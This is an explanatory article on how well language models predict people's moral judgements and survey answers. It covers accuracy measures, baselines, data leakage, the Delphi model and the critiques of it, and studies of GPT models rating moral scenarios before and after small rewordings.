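# How well language models predict people's moral judgements and survey answers

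## What is predicted and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Much of that text contains people's opinions and their judgements of one another, so a trained model can produce a plausible reply to "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" or "How much confidence do you have in banks?" Since about 2021, researchers have tested how closely such replies match people's own. Some of this work covers moral judgements, such as whether an act is acceptable, and the rest covers opinion surveys on politics, values and everyday life.

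Interest in these predictions is partly practical. A survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes product teams, marketers and policy analysts who consult simulated respondents instead. People also disagree about what such predictions are for. Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of moral judgements, drew criticism partly because its makers offered it as a future source of moral judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between describing moral judgements and prescribing them.

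A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, and prompting means getting a result through the wording of that text alone. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of one task. A base model has had only the first round of training, on general text, while a post-trained model, such as a public chatbot, has been trained further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. A persona is a description, placed in the prompt, of a person whose answers the model should imitate. In silicon sampling, a researcher gives the model a persona such as "female, in her thirties", collects a full set of survey answers, and repeats this over many personas to build a synthetic population (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data on one real individual.

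### Whose answer the model gives

Researchers can ask a model for its own answer, for the answer that most people would give, or for the answer of a particular person. They often report "accuracy" without distinguishing between the three.

To get the model's own answer, researchers give it a survey question with its options, without assigning it a persona. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard method, which treats the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as its response. A match with public opinion then means that the model's default output resembles the public's answers, even though the prompt didn't ask it to predict them.

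Results can depend heavily on which question a model is asked. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers gave six models short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They varied the seriousness of the crime and ended each prompt with one of three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it? Across 1,296 prompts, the models nearly always said that reporting was right, with a median share of "yes" above 0.9 for every model. They predicted that people would report much less often, and less still as the relationship grew closer. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers close to their verdicts on what is right. A model's own verdict is therefore a poor substitute for its prediction of what other people do. The experiment did not compare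 these predictions with the conduct of real witnesses, so the accuracy of the predictions is unknown.

Researchers can ask a model about a whole population in two ways. They can have it answer many times as individual respondents and add up the replies, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the first procedure emulation and the second estimation, and argue that confusing the two explains much of the disagreement in earlier studies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also addresses the gap between the two procedures.

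### Averages, distributions, individuals and effects

Suppose 1,000 people rate a policy from 1 to 4. A model might predict their average rating, the share who choose each number, or the rating a particular person gives. If half of them first read an argument for the policy, a model might also predict the treatment effect, which is the difference in average rating between those who read the argument and those who did not.

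A model that is accurate at one of these levels may not be accurate at the others. Chen and colleagues tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When asked for a probability for each option, the models predicted distributions very close to the real ones. But none of them predicted individual answers better than a simple table of how people with the same demographic traits usually reply.

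Tests on individuals are also harder to arrange because they need a real respondent to compare with each simulated one, and *RADIUS* (2026) points out that researchers rarely have such pairs. Most researchers therefore compare totals, using measures that differ from study to study.

A simulation can also match the totals on every question without producing respondents who resemble real people. Suppose half of the people answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. If every simulated respondent answers yes to one question and no to the other, the simulation can still match the 50% on each question, even though none of its respondents gives the same pair of answers as a real person. Kumagae and Kaneko tested for this across 100 questions at a time in two American surveys. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one, then compared these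 distances with those between real people. For all six models in their main test, real respondents were further from their nearest simulated match than they would be expected to be from their nearest match in a second human sample.

### The measures

The simplest score is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the prediction equals the answer. It is harsh on scales with many points, since a guess of 7 counts as wrong when the answer is 8. Some researchers therefore give partial credit and still call the result accuracy. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set for building digital twins, accuracy on numerical questions is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the range of possible answers, so the same guess on a scale from 0 to 10 earns 0.9. Two studies that both report 80% accuracy may therefore not be comparable.

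Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and it doesn't change if every prediction is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If four experiments have human effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points and the predictions are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is exactly 1, although every prediction is double the true effect.

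Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and truth regardless of direction, reveals the mistake. The gaps here are 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, so the error is 2.5 points. That is acceptable for a reader who only wants to know which of four messages works best, but not for someone planning how many participants an experiment needs, because overestimated effects lead to samples that are too small.

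High correlations also occur alongside overstated effects in real data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, repeated five social science experiments on simulated participants and found a correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human effect sizes. Every simulated effect was larger than the human one, and one was nine times as large. The correlation was also imprecise because there were only five experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.99. In a later revision with a newer model, correlations were still above 0.9, but the interview-based simulations overstated the effects by a median factor of about five.

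For distributions, many researchers use total variation distance. They take the difference between the predicted and the real share for each option, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The total variation distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the distributions match. An alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an option that some people chose. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with human shares of 60%, 35% and 5% and predicted shares of 60%, 40% and 0%. These distributions look similar, and the total variation distance between them is only 0.05.

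A second worked example shows why averages are not enough. If people's answers on a four-point scale split 25/25/25/25% and the model predicts 0/50/50/0%, both means are 2.5, so a comparison of averages finds no error. But the total variation distance is 0.5, and the variance, or average squared distance from the mean, falls from 1.25 to 0.25 because the model predicts none of the strong views at either end of the scale. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a milder real case. On one of its scales, the human mean was 3.579 and the digital twins' mean was 3.573, but the twins' answers on these scales consistently varied less from person to person.

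Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. In the same example, a prediction of 50/50/0/0% would also score 0.5, even though it lowers the mean to 1.5. Wasserstein distance measures how many steps along the scale answers must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.5 steps for the first prediction and 1.0 for the second.

The choice between these measures can decide whether a model looks useful. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and compared their predictions with a guess that gives each option an equal share. When base models answered as individual respondents, they beat the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. The post-trained models did worse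 than the base models at this task on both measures, but generally did better than the base models when asked directly for percentages.

Normalised accuracy is used for predictions of individuals' answers. People do not always answer a question the same way, so a model can hardly be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person repeats them. Researchers therefore ask participants the same questions again, often two weeks later, and divide the model's accuracy by the share of answers that participants repeat. If a model matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

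The figure of 0.85 is a ratio, so it does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. A model also scores 0.85 if it matches 40% of the answers of a person who repeats only 47% of their own. Random guessing scores above zero. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 81.25% of their survey answers and random guessing would have matched 27.03%, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.33.

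### Baselines and ceilings

An accuracy score needs a baseline for comparison. The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50% for a question with two options and 25% for one with four. Always predicting the majority answer is usually a stricter baseline. If nine in ten people call an act wrong, a program that always answers "wrong" is 90% accurate without using any information about the act. A conventional statistical model fitted to real answers is a stricter baseline still.

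In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all of these except chance on a Taiwanese election survey. They gave language models a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the respondent's answers to 14 others.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics only | 47.0% |
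| Weakest language model (Gemma3 27B) | 47.6% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

An accuracy of 52% on questions with three to eleven options is a weaker result than it may seem, because it is only 5.5 points above the rule in the first row, which needs no information about the respondent. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each question, so the models could have read the majority answer from it. The random forest, a standard statistical method, did better than any of the language models, but it had learned from about 960 respondents in the same survey, whereas they had seen no solved examples. Which comparison is fair depends on the use, because a team can fit a random forest only if it already has data. For a team with a thousand completed questionnaires, the forest is the better choice.

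The language models' predictions varied less than the real answers, a common complaint about such models, but so did the baseline predictions. The language models' standard deviation was on average between 67% and 85% of the human one, compared with 72% for the random forest and 38% for the regression. Some loss of variety seems to come with predicting individuals from limited information, whatever the method.

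Some baselines need no training sample from the target survey. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three models with a method based on how similar the survey questions are in meaning, and the models did not always do better. Such checks are easy to run, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends adding three to five statistical baselines to any ranking of models, because a ranking of language models alone cannot show whether a simpler method beats them all.

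The ceiling matters as much. When the target is a group's verdict, the right ceiling is people's agreement with each other. For a named individual, the relevant figure is how often that person gives the same answer twice. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives an example of the group case from outside survey research. Models and people sorted passages of speeches into categories, and the total variation distance between a group of models and the human readers was 0.49. This was close to the 0.45 between two groups of human readers, while random labels gave 0.75. With broader categories the models compared less well, at 0.32 against 0.19 between people.

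### Leakage

A well-chosen measure can still mislead if the model has already seen the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term leakage for any feature of a test that lets a model draw on information it should not have. Contamination is leakage in which the test material was in the training text. The model may then repeat what it has memorised, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can inflate scores, especially when copies of the material are spread across the web.

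A model may have seen the results of a survey or moral scenario study during training, because news reports print the percentages from major polls and psychologists often publish their scenarios together with the average ratings. Recalling a published figure is a different skill from predicting how people would answer a new question. Recall is probably a greater risk for predictions of averages and distributions than for predictions of individuals' answers, which are usually stored in data files and seldom appear in articles.

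One safeguard is to test a model on data that became public after its training text was collected. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with training data up to April 2023 on a wave of an American household survey released in October 2024. The model could not have copied answers from the new file, but earlier waves could still have helped it if the survey repeats its questions and opinions have barely changed. Old data can also understate a model's accuracy. The Pew answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, so a model trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 may be marked wrong for reflecting more recent opinions.

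New questions are therefore the stronger test. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly. It missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. The difference in error does not prove leakage, since familiar questions may simply be easier to predict. Either way, a low error on a frequently polled question is weak evidence that a simulation will be accurate on an unfamiliar one.

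## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a verdict, in this case "It's bad". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington released it on 14 October 2021, with a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) and a website where anyone could type in a situation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the preprint, reports over four million queries to the site. The peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and describes Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of American participants.

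### How the team built it

The training set, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four older data sets. Social Chemistry pairs everyday actions with rules of thumb about them. Moral Stories contains short narratives in which someone acts morally or immorally. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts labelled for offensiveness. The fourth is ETHICS, a test of moral prediction, from which the team took only short, clear-cut scenarios. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, supplied the judgements.

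| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Annotators, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | 89% white, 66% under 40, 80% with some college education |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 77% white, 56% under 40, 89% with some college education |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | No demographic data |

The annotator figures come from Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır's audit of Delphi, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). They also note that workers on Mechanical Turk, the Amazon platform used to collect much of this data, are more likely than Americans in general to be Democrats. Many of the situations come from Reddit, particularly a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

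The 1.7 million figure counts training examples, not separate human decisions. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, and Moral Stories has 12,000 narratives. The team used templates to make more examples from these. An action could appear alone, with its situation, or with its situation and the person's intention, and each version could also become a question. The team also varied punctuation, capitals and word forms so that small differences in typing would matter less.

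About 478,000 of the examples are statements to accept or reject. For instance, a program turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and Delphi learned to agree with the first and disagree with the second. The remaining 1.2 million or so describe a situation for Delphi to judge. The original system also learned to choose the worse of two actions from a fifth data set, Scruples, but the team removed that function from the website soon after release and left it out of the 2025 paper.

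Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a model that three members of the Delphi team and another researcher had already made by training T5-11B further on questions that require common sense. T5-11B is a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jiang and colleagues chose UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on facts about the physical world. For example, judging a dare to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that it is dangerous. They then fine-tuned UNICORN on the Norm Bank, which took about three days.

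Delphi gives each answer as both a class and a short phrase, such as "it's rude" or "no, women can". The class is good, bad or discretionary for a situation, and agree or disagree for a statement.

### How well it predicted

The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 Norm Bank items it had not seen in training and report 92.8% agreement with crowdworkers. Three crowdworkers judged each of Delphi's written answers, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. This test is fairly lenient, because someone who would have written "it's wrong" may also accept "it's rude". Scores based on fixed labels depend heavily on the number of classes. Fraser and colleagues cite 80.4% for the original Delphi when good, discretionary and bad are separate classes, and 94.5% when good and discretionary are merged. The two-class score fell to 84.3% on a harder test set from outside the training sources.

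Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% when trained on all of them. Much of its success therefore probably comes from what UNICORN had already learned, plus a small number of examples that showed it how annotators phrase their verdicts. This is hard to state more precisely because the paper's main comparisons are with other language models, not with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

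Without seeing any examples first, GPT-3 agreed with crowdworkers on 60.2% of items, GPT-3.5 on 79.4% and GPT-4 on 79.5%. When GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, its score rose to 82.8%, above that of the much newer GPT-4 without examples. Part of Delphi's lead therefore reflects its familiarity with the labels. The comparison still shows whether special training helped in practice, but it does not show that GPT-4 knew much less about people's moral views than Delphi did.

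The comparison is also limited to older models. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), the first preprint reported 92.1% for Delphi against 52.3% for GPT-3, and the team took this as evidence that scale alone does not give a model human values. The newest model tested in the 2025 Delphi paper is GPT-4, which dates from 2023. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes Delphi as substantially better than GPT-4, which is true of the Delphi paper's test, but it also cites a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 other moral scenarios. Prompting matters too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test on cases where breaking a rule might be justified, and models predicted people's judgements better when told to reason step by step.

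The closest later evidence concerns social norms in general. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared language models with individual participants on the same scenarios and found that the models had lower average error. This provides a human benchmark that Delphi's headline figure lacks. But the scenarios were not from the Norm Bank, so the result doesn't show whether a current general-purpose model would match Delphi there.

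Delphi was good at adjusting its judgements when a situation gained new details. The researchers tested this on 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It called mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. Its accuracy on the set was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When added context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's moved in the same direction every time, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change also matched. A model that reacted only to words such as "killing" could not do this. However, the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and visitors to the website soon found less clear-cut ones.

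### Where it failed

In one of their own tests, the researchers wrote 38 sentence templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and filled each with 213 different identities in turn. The identities came from 12 categories, including race, gender, religion and income. This produced 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The researchers counted every answer that conflicted with the Declaration as an error.

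Delphi got 1.3% of the statements wrong, or about 105, and the errors were concentrated in a few groups. The error rate was 6.07% for socioeconomic groups (including poor, homeless and lower-class people), 2.96% for people identified by continent and 1.81% for people identified by country. People from North Korea and Iran were among the worst affected. Delphi made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. It also denied some rights to wealthy and beautiful people, though less often than to marginalised groups.

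When the researchers added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Without "should", some of the statements could be about either what the law guarantees or what people get in practice. A model that rejects a statement about homeless people, for example, may be reflecting that many of them cannot exercise the right. This ambiguity can explain only some of the errors, because even with the clearer wording the model made more errors about a few groups, including homeless people and North Koreans, than about others.

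Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was uneven. It called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Nautilus reported that Delphi called it okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing. That looks like bias, but it might also be an accurate prediction of what American crowdworkers would say. Only a survey asking them about both sentences could show whether it is.

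Other failures were clearly errors of prediction. Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make on queries like the team's example, "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Almost anyone can see that new jobs do not justify mass murder. Delphi had learned that context can excuse an act, as with the bear, but it had no separate step for weighing how strong a particular excuse is.

### Rawls and the repairs

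Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by citing a "decision procedure for ethics" that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many people with moral cases and look for common patterns in their judgements. Rawls never carried this out, and the team presents Delphi as a large-scale version of it. They see two advantages over programming a machine with moral principles. Principles are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. And researchers who train a model on many people's verdicts have less need to rely on their own values.

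But a crowd can share a prejudice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that moral theory must "work from both ends", a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Sometimes people should revise a principle because it conflicts with their firm judgements about cases, and sometimes they should give up a widespread judgement because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does only the half that starts from judgements, and they built two modified systems to add top-down constraints.

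The first, Delphi+, is trained on more data. The team selected 78,131 queries from the website, most of them about gender, race and other social identities, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers and correct the wrong ones. This produced about 200,000 new training examples. The error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the statements were worded with "should". Crowdworkers still made the corrections, so the researchers imposed a top-down constraint only through their choice of topics.

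The hybrid system adds explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it goes through four steps:

1. It rewords the sentence in several ways and splits it into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on the whole sentence, the rewordings and the parts. It also collects verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". A separate model of everyday knowledge supplies likely motives and consequences for the rules to work on.
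3. It arranges all these verdicts in a graph and draws a line between any two that contradict each other.
4. It looks for the best set of verdicts to keep, and takes a majority vote among them.

In the fourth step, the program maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ adds one point if the program drops at least one of the two verdicts. Delphi's verdict on the whole sentence has a weight of 3, and each rule's verdict has a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi's verdict on an act is positive and the verdicts on four rules are negative. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 for the rules plus 4 for the resolved contradictions, or 8, so the program drops it. With three rules, both choices score 6.

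The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the website, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It classified "mass genocide for greater good" as wrong, and a user can trace which verdicts led to that result. However, someone has to choose the rules and their weights. The team says that its use of Gert's principles is not an endorsement and that others could substitute different ones. But any choice brings back the researchers' discretion, which learning from a crowd was supposed to reduce.

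### An audit with questionnaires for people

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know whether Delphi had learned general moral principles from the individual judgements it was trained on, and if so, whose. They adapted three psychological questionnaires to its input format. Because Delphi is sensitive to wording, they phrased most questions in several ways and averaged the results.

Delphi's answers to a questionnaire about the grounds of morality gave most weight to personal autonomy, then to religion and purity, and least to community. Its answers to a second questionnaire ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. On a scale of utilitarian beliefs, its answers agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight and with none about harming one person for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's moral judgements resemble those of young,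 liberal, highly educated Westerners, who also supplied most of its data.

They then used this profile to predict Delphi's verdicts on well-known stories from moral psychology, and several predictions failed. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five, despite having rejected every such trade-off on the questionnaire. As expected, it disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose. It also condemned the acts in all five stories about disgusting but harmless behaviour, including one in which a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In the original study, people whose ethics centred on autonomy and harm were unlikely to condemn these acts.

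Delphi's answers can be compared with human ratings on 16 stories about breaches of convention, such as one in which a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. Delphi called 11 of the acts wrong, whereas 330 people gave such behaviour an average rating of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi's developers deliberately mixed moral and social norms in the Norm Bank, arguing that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between them. But the people who rated these stories did separate odd behaviour from immoral behaviour, so a model meant to predict their judgements should too.

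Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that their audit has limits. They based their prompts on questionnaires designed for people, and other wordings might have produced other scores. In the religious part of one questionnaire, Delphi scored 3.5 out of 10 on a statement about religious tradition and 10 out of 10 on one about scripture. Because neighbouring items can score so differently, the overall profile is suggestive at best. The ketchup result doesn't depend on the profile and is stronger evidence.

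### Description or prescription

The best-known critique of Delphi is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), who argue that a system of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy", even if its predictions are perfect. They distinguish descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe, from normative ethics, which concerns what people ought to do. A collection of crowdworkers' verdicts is descriptive, but in their view a program that takes a new situation and returns "it's wrong" is making a normative claim, because to call something wrong is to say that nobody should do it.

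Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. Moral questions have no answer that someone can measure, unlike the weight of an ox, which the average of many people's guesses can closely match. Prejudice against Roma is common in much of Europe, and in some areas most people share it, so a model trained on typical opinions there could present that prejudice as a moral verdict. Majorities once accepted slavery, and societies came to reject it through argument and dissent. They fear that automatic verdicts cut this process short, particularly because nobody in particular holds the views that Delphi produces and can defend or withdraw them, as a crowdworker can with a judgement of their own.

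Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes people's moral judgements. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgements, without endorsing them, and they write that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority for everyday decisions. Each answer on the website came with a notice that it was extrapolated from a survey of American crowdworkers and might be offensive. In response to concerns about moral disagreement, the team cites research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. This research helps address the concern for murder and theft, but much less for questions that divide people within a single country.

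Abortion is one of these. In response to "aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi returned "It's murder", and a later one returned "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compared these answers with a 2021 Pew poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Neither answer describes this split in opinion, and Delphi's format doesn't allow an answer that says roughly how many people take each view.

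The wording of the outputs is a problem for the team's defence. A survey could confirm or refute the claim "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude". But "It's rude" is a moral judgement, and "You shouldn't", which Delphi returned for driving a friend to the airport without a licence, is an instruction. Careful readers can learn from a notice next to the answer how to take it, but the answer is still worded as a verdict.

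The team's tests and applications also go beyond description. The human rights test measured Delphi against what the Declaration requires rather than what crowdworkers believe, so accurately predicting a popular prejudice would have counted as an error. For Delphi+, the researchers chose topics where they wanted better answers for reasons of justice. They also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards more morally positive sentences. In a separate study, three of them and two other researchers used it to keep characters in a text-based game from doing harm. These choices may all be sensible, but each treats some verdicts as better than others, which a purely descriptive project has no reason to do.

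Talat and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they suggest that any model of moral judgement must be normative. They allow that the data might help to describe a population's ethical views, provided that researchers check the results against surveys and other established methods. A model that predicted how opinion splits in a named population would be descriptive in this sense. Scruples, the data set that Delphi used for comparing actions, already records how an online community's votes divide. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites work of this kind as a reason to take account of disagreement rather than reduce a community to one label.

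Fraser and colleagues doubt that even accurate predictions of people's moral judgements would do much to make machines behave ethically. If a model correctly predicts that 70% of people think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong, its designers still have to decide what a machine should do. They cite the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars, in which participants tended to prefer that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. Few people would want a car to act on that preference, even if a program could predict it perfectly.

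## GPT-3.5 and 464 moral scenarios, before and after rewording

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi specifically to make moral judgements and trained it on 1.7 million of them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model, but its ratings of moral scenarios also resembled people's. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) took 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers and asked GPT-3.5 to rate how moral each act was. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings.

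The acts included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. Ratings ran from −4 for very immoral to 4 for very moral. The prompt contained 16 other scenarios from one of the five papers as examples of how to use the scale. The human ratings from that paper could be separated by age and gender, and GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation above 0.93 with those of every group. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could predict how the groups differ, because a single set of ratings will fit both younger and older people if they mostly agree about these acts.

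Because the scenarios came from published papers, Dillion and colleagues checked whether they had leaked into GPT-3.5's training data, and they report that the model had not merely memorised them. But training on these scenarios, or on many like them, may still have improved its predictions even if it cannot reproduce the text.

The researchers called their result "just one anecdote" and suggested that morality might be an easy subject for a language model because moral judgements depend heavily on a few features that a short description usually makes plain, such as whether someone acted on purpose, whether they caused damage and whether the victim was vulnerable. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't, perhaps because loyalty conflicts with good sportsmanship in that case. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies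 in war more harshly than people did. The researchers offered these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them on further cases.

They also cautioned that the correlation concerns only averages. They thought a language model can act as just one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgements to the most common opinion. They expected the best results for Western speakers of English, who wrote much of the training text, and none for peoples whose views are missing from it, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

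### Why GPT-3.5 beat Delphi

GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi on these scenarios, although Delphi had beaten both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its own test data. Two of the four researchers worked at the Allen Institute for AI, where Delphi was developed, so they had no obvious reason to be biased against it. Their article doesn't include Delphi's score or an explanation for the result.

Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the reversal. Most people consider both murder and lying immoral but murder far worse, and a rating scale can record that difference much more precisely than Delphi's three classes. Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 no solved examples, whereas Dillion and colleagues gave it 16. Each model therefore did better on the test whose answer format it had already seen.

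### Close correlation, wrong ratings

Errors that stretch or shift the whole scale don't lower a correlation, and GPT models make such errors on moral scenarios. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a test, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

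One model used only nine different ratings for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because averages over many people are rarely round numbers and a single answer often is. The 52 gaps matter more to a researcher who needs the rating itself, for example to choose two acts that people consider equally wrong.

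### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Sarah Schröder and colleagues suspected that the 0.95 correlation depended on familiar wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), they changed the meaning of 30 of the 464 scenarios with as few edits as possible. In one item, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

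The researchers collected ratings from 374 Americans who passed an attention check. Each person saw either the original or the reworded scenarios. The researchers gave four models the same instructions, including a warning that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not errors, along with some rated examples. They ran each query ten times and averaged the answers.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
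|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

In the published ratings for the original wording, people rated every act at least 1.9 points above or below zero, so the set contained no borderline cases. A rule that gave 3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would also have reached a correlation of 0.99 with these ratings. The table's left-hand column therefore shows little more than that the models could tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones.

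A program that ignored the changes and repeated people's ratings of the original sentences would correlate at 0.54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. The two GPT models did no better than this baseline. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with only 30 items the advantage is uncertain.

Centaur was the most demanding case because its makers had designed it to imitate participants in experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, and claimed that the model could predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. On the moral scenarios it behaved much like the original Llama model, so the fine-tuning seems to have made little difference here. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim about "any experiment", but it doesn't show how well Centaur predicts behaviour in experiments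 closer to its training data. Schröder and colleagues also cite critics who say that Centaur had not faced difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it.

### What the rewording test supports

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise according to similarity of text rather than similarity of meaning. Their data support a weaker claim, that sensitivity to meaning seems to be a matter of degree and to differ between models. After rewording, GPT-4o-mini's average rating stayed on the same side of zero for all 30 items, while the human average crossed zero on eight, sometimes only just. But Llama's ratings moved by more than a point on average, which would be unexpected if it responded only to overlap in wording.

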